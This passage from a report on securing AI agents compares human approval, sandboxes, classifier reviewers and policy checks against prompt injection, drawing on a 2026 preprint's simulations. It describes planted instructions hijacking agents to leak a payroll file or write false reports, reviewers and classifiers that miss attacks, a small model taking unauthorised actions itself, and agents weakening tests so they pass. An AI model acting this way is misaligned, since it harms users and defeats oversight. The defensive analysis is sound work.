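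### Fewer requests, and sandboxes

If too many requests wear people out, the remedy is to ask less often and only about actions that matter. People do seem to be more careful about such actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Similarly, participants in Tang and colleagues' study examined an order when the agent asked them to confirm it.

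This remedy didn't help in Yan's experiment, where people blocked no more of the overreach when a model reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so reducing hundreds of requests might still help. But the result shows that people also approve unwanted actions while they are fresh. To avoid those errors, people need better information about the action, which made a large difference in Hossain and colleagues' study.

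A sandbox can remove the need for an agent to ask permission, because an action that cannot affect anything outside the sandbox needs less checking. Salerno and colleagues found that 82.2% of the practitioners they surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the interviewees said they pay less attention to requests there, which is reasonable as long as the sandbox works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

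Sandboxes suit coding agents better than mail assistants that have to send messages to customers, because a coding agent can do most of its work on a copy of the files.

Survey answers also suggest that people worry less about the early steps of the payroll attack, which only read messages and files. Nearly all of Salerno and colleagues' respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable granting read-only access than other kinds. But 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, though people who use a mail assistant have already given it access to their email.

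### A model as the reviewer

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier's decision. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* passes on the error rates that Anthropic published for it:

| Test | Size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests from inside Anthropic | 10,000 | 0.4% of harmless actions wrongly blocked |
| Actions in which Claude had overreached | 52 | 17% missed |
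| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the later comparison with human testers, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. None of these tests shows how well the classifier would do against an attacker who had studied it.

A 0.4% error rate would wrongly block about 20 of the reviewer's 5,000 harmless requests, a small burden compared with 46 hours of reading. According to Hyrax, the classifier also blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted.

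But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic still recommends isolated environments when auto mode is on.

A more basic objection to using a language model as the reviewer is that an attacker may be able to hijack it too. Yan raises this about a classifier that reads the names and descriptions of tools, because whoever supplies a tool can plant instructions there. If the same text could mislead both the agent and its reviewer, the second model would add much less protection than expected from its error rate.

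*Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, a newsletter article, explains that Anthropic deliberately isolates auto mode's classifier from the content of files and web pages. The stranger's message would therefore not reach the classifier directly. But the classifier still has to read the action that the agent proposes, and a hijacked agent writes that action under the attacker's influence. The classifier also can't tell that an outside address came from the stranger's message, because it never sees that message.

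Some designs give the final decision back to a person. If Claude keeps trying to take actions that the classifier has blocked, auto mode eventually asks the user. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, along with three actions that the tasks required. The participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had refused all ten actions, no overreach would have gone ahead, but the assistant would have failed to do three things its user needed.

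## Human review alone, and human review behind a policy check

Suppose a reviewer refuses 90% of an agent's hostile requests, which is better than people did in any of the experiments where they judged an agent's actions one at a time. The chance that at least one of *n* hostile requests gets through is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65% after 10 requests and 93% after 25. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the group that saw the clearest requests caught 76%. At that rate, the chance is 94% after 10 requests.

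The formula treats each try as independent, as it does for repeated attacks on a model. If the reviewer ends the session after the first suspicious request, the attacker gets only one try, with a 10% chance of success. A reviewer who refuses the request but continues the session may become less careful, which would make the true chance higher than the formula gives.

A policy check applies the same rule no matter how many times an attacker tries. If the rule allows attachments only to people in the user's address book, every attempt to mail the payroll file to a stranger fails. But the rule will also allow every attack that uses only permitted actions, while a person might notice that something is wrong. An obvious design is to have code refuse whatever a rule can identify as forbidden and ask a person only about the rest.

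### Four policy checks against the same attacks

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares this design with its parts. It is a preprint by researchers in Iraq, one of whom leads AI and cybersecurity at an oil company. They built a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read things such as email and files, and the other seven take actions such as sending an email, deleting a file or adjusting a setting on industrial equipment. In every attack, the planted instruction is in something the agent reads. A separate program compares each executed call with what the user authorised.

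They wrote four policy checks of increasing strictness and tested them on 33 attack variants, each harmful if the software executed it. The last column comes from a simulation in which an attacker has up to 25 attempts and revises each one.

| Policy check | What it allows | Variants admitted, of 33 | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | Any call to a permitted tool | 27 | 85% |
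| Simple detail checks | Permitted tools, if details such as the recipient look right | 18 | 85% |
| Hardened detail checks | The same, with more careful comparison of the details | 6 | 31% |
| Task-bound check | Only calls this user's request authorises, with limits on where confidential data can go | 1 | 8% |

The simple and hardened checks enforce much the same rules, but the hardened one is better programmed. Each let through 15% of single attempts by attackers who did not vary the details of their calls. A company that tested its check only against such attacks could therefore mistake a simple check for a hardened one.

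### The checks with real models

The researchers then replaced the simulated agent with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 156 static attacks on each model with each defence. The table shows separately how often the model proposed the attacker's call and how often the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: achieved | 7B: proposed | 7B: achieved |
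|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| A warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool allow-list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Hardened detail checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound check | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Task-bound check, spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the task-bound check in place, both models were still hijacked in most episodes, but the check stopped nearly all of the resulting calls. Fourteen attacks succeeded, 2 on the smaller model and 12 on the larger. All of them were on one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker wanted it to include a false statement about pressure. Each of the 13 tasks had 12 attacks, so the larger model must have written the false report every time.

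The 7.7% is therefore one task in 13, and a test with more report-writing would have produced a higher figure. It may also be too low for that task, because the scoring program counted a report as false only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase.

The check did not make either model less useful. The larger one completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without it. The smaller one improved from 50% to 71%, because without a check it took unauthorised actions of its own in 40% of harmless runs. Adding spotlighting and a detector reduced the smaller model's completion rate to 44%. On the larger model, the detector stopped every attack without making the model less useful, outperforming the check. However, nobody adapted the attacks to get past the detector.

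### Adding a simulated reviewer

No people took part in the next stage. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who refuses a hostile request with probability

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*

Here *L* represents fatigue and is the average number of approval requests per harmless task. The variable *k* represents the effect of repeated asking and is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker plus the number of earlier requests in the same episode. The "max" limits the loss from fatigue to 70% of the reviewer's ability.

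Suppose harmless tasks produce an average of 0.57 requests, and the attacker's proposal is the sixth request in its episode, so *k* is 5. The fatigue term is 1 − 0.3 × 0.57, or 0.83, and 0.93^5 is 0.70. The reviewer then refuses with probability 0.9 × 0.83 × 0.70, or 52%, compared with 75% for the first request. If all six requests were hostile, the chance that at least one got through would be 94%, compared with 47% for a reviewer whose refusal rate stayed at 90%.

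Each tool has a severity score from 0 to 10. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, running a command 8, changing equipment settings 9 and leaking confidential data 10. In the full design, the reviewer sees every action that passes the policy check and scores 8 or more. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the threshold drops to 3. Lowering the threshold this way requires only a crude form of origin tracking, a label on the whole session.

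The next table shows results for a fully hijacked model, which follows every planted instruction and goes through all the attack variants. An action is severe if it scores at least 8. Harm is the score of the worst action in each episode, averaged over all episodes.

| Design | Requests per harmless task | Episodes with an unauthorised action | Episodes with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
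| Review alone | 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Tool allow-list and review | 0.57 | 75% | 54% | 5.92 |
| Hardened detail checks and review | 0.56 | 35% | 2% | 1.70 |
| Task-bound check alone | 0 | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound check, review of severe actions only | 0.31 | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound check, review of severe actions and after untrusted content | 0.57 | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |

Review alone failed completely here, but this is the harshest test in the paper. Review reduced the attack success rate from 63% to 18% for a single attempt on an ordinary model, and from 100% to 64% for an adaptive attacker with 25 attempts. The complete failure came mainly from the number of requests rather than from fatigue, because a small chance of error on each request adds up over many requests. When the researchers removed both fatigue and the effect of repeated asking, the fully hijacked model still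 reached a severe action in 92.6% of episodes.

Asking a person to approve severe actions prevented no additional harm, because the task-bound check had already blocked every hostile call that scored 8 or more. The reviewer still had to answer 0.31 requests per harmless task. The whole improvement from 0.69 to 0.26 came from reviewing minor, permitted actions after the agent had read untrusted content. When the researchers sent severe actions to the reviewer only if untrusted content was involved, requests fell by a third and harm stayed about the same.

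That saving would be risky with a weaker check. With the hardened detail checks, the same change raised the rate of severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7% when origin tracking failed, because those actions were then not sent to the reviewer.

The result also depends on having a complete set of rules. In another simulation, each rule was missing with some probability:

| Share of rules present | Harm with the task-bound check alone | With review of severe actions | With review of severe actions and after untrusted content |
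|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.73 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.67 | 4.43 |
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

When a fifth of the rules are missing, requiring human approval for severe actions prevents some harm. Most operators should doubt that their rules are complete, so they have a reason to keep this review. But it prevents only part of the harm that the missing rules would have prevented. With 60% of the rules and full review, harm is still three times as high as with all the rules and no review.

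### Capping the number of requests

A cap limits how many approval requests an agent can make in one episode. The software refuses any requests beyond the cap without showing them to anyone. This limits *n* in the formula at the start of this section, so the attacker gets one or two chances at the reviewer instead of 25.

| Cap per episode | Review alone: severe actions | Review alone: harm | Task-bound check and review: harm |
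|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 0.24 |
| No cap | 100% | 10.00 | 0.24 |

(The last column starts from 0.24 instead of 0.26 because it comes from a separate run of the simulation.)

Capping the reviewer at one request per episode makes review alone far safer, but the reviewer still lets through a severe action in about one episode in six. The cap also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed under review alone from 99.5% to 95.4%, while a cap of two had almost no effect on completion. When review sat behind the task-bound check, a cap of one lowered completion by only half a percentage point.

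These drawbacks are small partly because the simulated tasks are short. Each needs one to three tool calls, so few require a second approval. A mail assistant that answers a dozen customers in one morning would reach a cap of two almost immediately, so its operator would have to count requests separately for each reply the user asked for. An attacker could also use up the cap so that the software blocks the user's own actions. Aljumaily and colleagues leave such disruption out of their study, and it is usually less serious than theft.

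A cap for each episode also resets with each new episode. Against a reviewer who catches 90% of malicious requests, an attacker who gets one request reviewed on each of ten days has the same 65% chance of getting at least one approved as an attacker who makes ten requests in an hour. The cap does give the operator time to investigate a refused request, which is a sign that something may be wrong, and to block the sender before the next attempt. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor who criticised allow-lists, has called for monitoring that works as fast as the agents do and for automatic ways to stop them. He also warned that manual review can fail once an agent is carrying out the actions, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

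### How much weight the simulation can bear

None of the numbers in the reviewer formula came from observing people. With 0.57 requests per task, the simulated reviewer starts by catching 75% of hostile requests, which happens to match the best group in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. But Anthropic's testers, who were busy coding, caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer with that catch rate would remove at most 14% of the harm left by the task-bound check, lowering it from 0.69 to about 0.6.

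In the formula, the reviewer is also equally likely to catch every kind of attack. But an email to an unknown address looks suspicious, while a false pressure reading in a report looks like any other reading unless the reviewer checks the gauge. The task-bound check leaves the reviewer mainly with attacks of the second kind. The reduction to 0.26 therefore depends on people catching errors that they are probably bad at catching. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, for example, programmers fixed only 39% of silent defects.

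The remaining attacks could still be serious despite the harm score of 0.69, because the researchers scored each tool, not what the agent did with it. A false report scores 3 because writing a file scores 3. At an oil company, a false pressure reading might be one of the most dangerous things an agent could produce. The researchers advise operators who think so to lower the threshold for review. The scoring also leaves out false statements in the agent's answer to its user, because it covers only tool calls that change something.

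The workload of 0.57 requests assumes that the agent reads untrusted content in 40% of harmless episodes. A mail assistant reads untrusted content in nearly every harmless episode, so its user would face more requests.

The zero for severe actions has a different weakness. The task-bound check and the scoring program used the same list of authorised calls, so the check was almost bound to catch whatever the scorer counted. A real operator must infer from the user's request which calls to authorise, and can get this wrong. The paper acknowledges the overlap and treats the gaps in the weaker checks as more informative than the strongest check's near-perfect score.

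Two of the paper's other assumptions failed when the researchers compared them with real models. The first was that a model obeys more often as attacks get stronger. On the 1.5B model, one moderate attack worked 50% of the time and a supposedly stronger one 4%. The second was that persistence eventually defeats every defence based on prompts and detectors. On the 7B model, none of ten attempts succeeded against spotlighting and a detector, although those attacks were static and the assumption was about adaptive ones.

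Neither failure affects the policy checks much. When the researchers put the measured obedience rates into the simulation, the task-bound check still let through 7.7% of attacks after ten attempts. In 200 further simulations with varied assumptions about the model, the figure after five attempts mostly stayed between 5% and 8%, while the figure for a warning in the prompt ranged from 54% to 100%. The failures are a reason to be careful with the reviewer formula, which nobody has tested. Whatever the formula's constants, a policy check whose code and rules are right will block a forbidden action however often the agent requests it, which no human reviewer can guarantee.

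### What security agencies and OWASP recommend

In May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on AI agents. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, summarised the recommendations as limiting agents' autonomy and access, layering defences, and monitoring agents continuously. The Australian Signals Directorate's version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026), includes an example similar to the mail assistant, in which instructions planted in a phishing email cause an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

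Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agencies want a person to approve actions "where the cost of error is high", such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. In July, ASD (2026) again recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, along with limiting an agent to the permissions it needs for its approved tasks. In August, ASD (2026) gave individuals stricter advice, telling them to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do. That advice would rule out giving an assistant free access to an inbox and a payroll file.

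According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's August 2026 list of risks advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's own resistance, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. The same list moved "excessive agency", meaning too many functions, permissions or unsupervised decisions, from sixth place to third. OWASP's *General controls* tells organisations to write down levels of oversight and actions that an agent may never take alone, and to build them into technical policy. This is the basic form of human review behind a policy check, in which organisations decide in advance when the system must ask a person and code enforces that decision.

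OWASP also treats the reviewer as a possible point of failure. In December, OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents that includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that reviewers who focus on the change they asked for miss the other files the agent changed. It calls this the most common review failure in work with coding agents but gives no figures.

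According to Aljumaily and colleagues, NIST's 2023 guide to operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment, requires security controls to respect a plant's performance, reliability and safety. An approval request that delays an urgent command could violate that requirement, so an industrial operator may have to rely on fixed limits where an office could wait for a person's approval.

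In the simulation, reviewing severe actions added nothing to the strictest check. But most organisations don't have a complete set of rules for every task, so the approval of high-impact actions that the agencies emphasise gives them some protection where a rule is missing. The simulation suggests that they might also require approval for any permitted change the agent proposes after reading something untrusted.

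### Four jobs

How the design works in practice depends on the agent's job. The table's rules are examples inferred from the evidence so far, since nobody has tested these four arrangements side by side.

| Job | What the policy check enforces | What a person approves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser without tools | No links or images that could carry data out | Nothing | A false or incomplete summary |
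| Sandboxed coding agent | No live systems, no lasting credentials, few network addresses | The finished change | A hidden flaw in code that looks right |
| Mail assistant | Reading only, unless the user asks for a reply; attachments only to known people | Each outgoing message | A false summary, or a bad message to a permitted recipient |
| Payment agent | Known payees, with limits on each payment and on the total | New payees and large sums | A forged bill that fits the rules |

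A summariser takes no actions, so a human has nothing to approve. Once the display blocks outside images and links, almost all of the remaining risk is that the reader believes something false and doesn't check the original message. If the summary goes to another program instead of a person, nobody checks the original, and that program needs its own limits.

The coding agent suits the combined design best. Because its commands stay inside the sandbox, a developer can review its work once, when deciding whether to accept the finished change.

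Code can make this one review easier. OWASP suggests automatic checks that flag deleted tests, changes to build settings and edits to files outside the scope of the task. It also suggests rules that send sensitive files to particular reviewers. It warns that an agent may get its tests to pass by weakening them, so a developer shouldn't treat a passing test as independent evidence when the same agent wrote both the code and the test. Changes to the files that hold the agent's standing instructions should also require the developer's approval, because those instructions persist between sessions, like saved notes. These measures won't reliably expose a subtle flaw in a file the agent was supposed to edit.

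How often the mail assistant needs the user's approval depends on the policy's rules. If the user asks for a summary, the policy check can withhold the sending tool, as Progent does, so the user has nothing to approve. If the user asks for replies, the assistant will have read untrusted mail, so the user should review every outgoing message. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median review time with the clearest requests was 33 seconds. At that rate, reviewing twenty replies a day would take 11 minutes. Participants also refused about 14% of legitimate actions, which would mean roughly three good replies held back each day.

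The user can review these messages well because the recipient wrote in first and the user can compare the draft with the original email. The rule on attachments should already have stopped the payroll file, but the user still has to catch replies that contain too much, such as a private note copied into a message to a customer. In a department that sends thousands of replies, reading them takes many hours, and managers will be tempted to approve them in batches. An operator could instead let the assistant send standard replies from fixed templates without review and have users review only the rest.

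None of the tools in the simulation made payments, so its figures don't apply directly to the payment agent. But Aljumaily and colleagues argue that fixed rules work best where an action has a small number of well-defined details. A payment has few: a payee, an amount, an account and a date. Code can compare all of them with the company's records, but it can't tell whether the company owes the money.

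That question goes to the reviewer, who may be no better informed than the agent. The company can require a phone call or a second signature, as it would for the clerk with a forged approval. If two people check separately and each approves 24% of forgeries, both would approve about 6% of them. But if both only read the same forged bill, they may well make the same mistake.

A limit on the size of each payment can matter more than the reviewer's skill. Suppose a company receives 20 forged bills in a year, its agent proposes to pay half of them, and a reviewer approves 24% of those (the first two numbers are invented). The company would make about 2.4 fraudulent payments a year on average. It would lose at most about $4,800 a year on average with a limit of $2,000 per payment, and at most about $120,000 with a limit of $50,000. To bring the $120,000 down to $4,800 without lowering the limit,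 the reviewer would have to approve no more than about 1% of the forged bills the agent proposes to pay.
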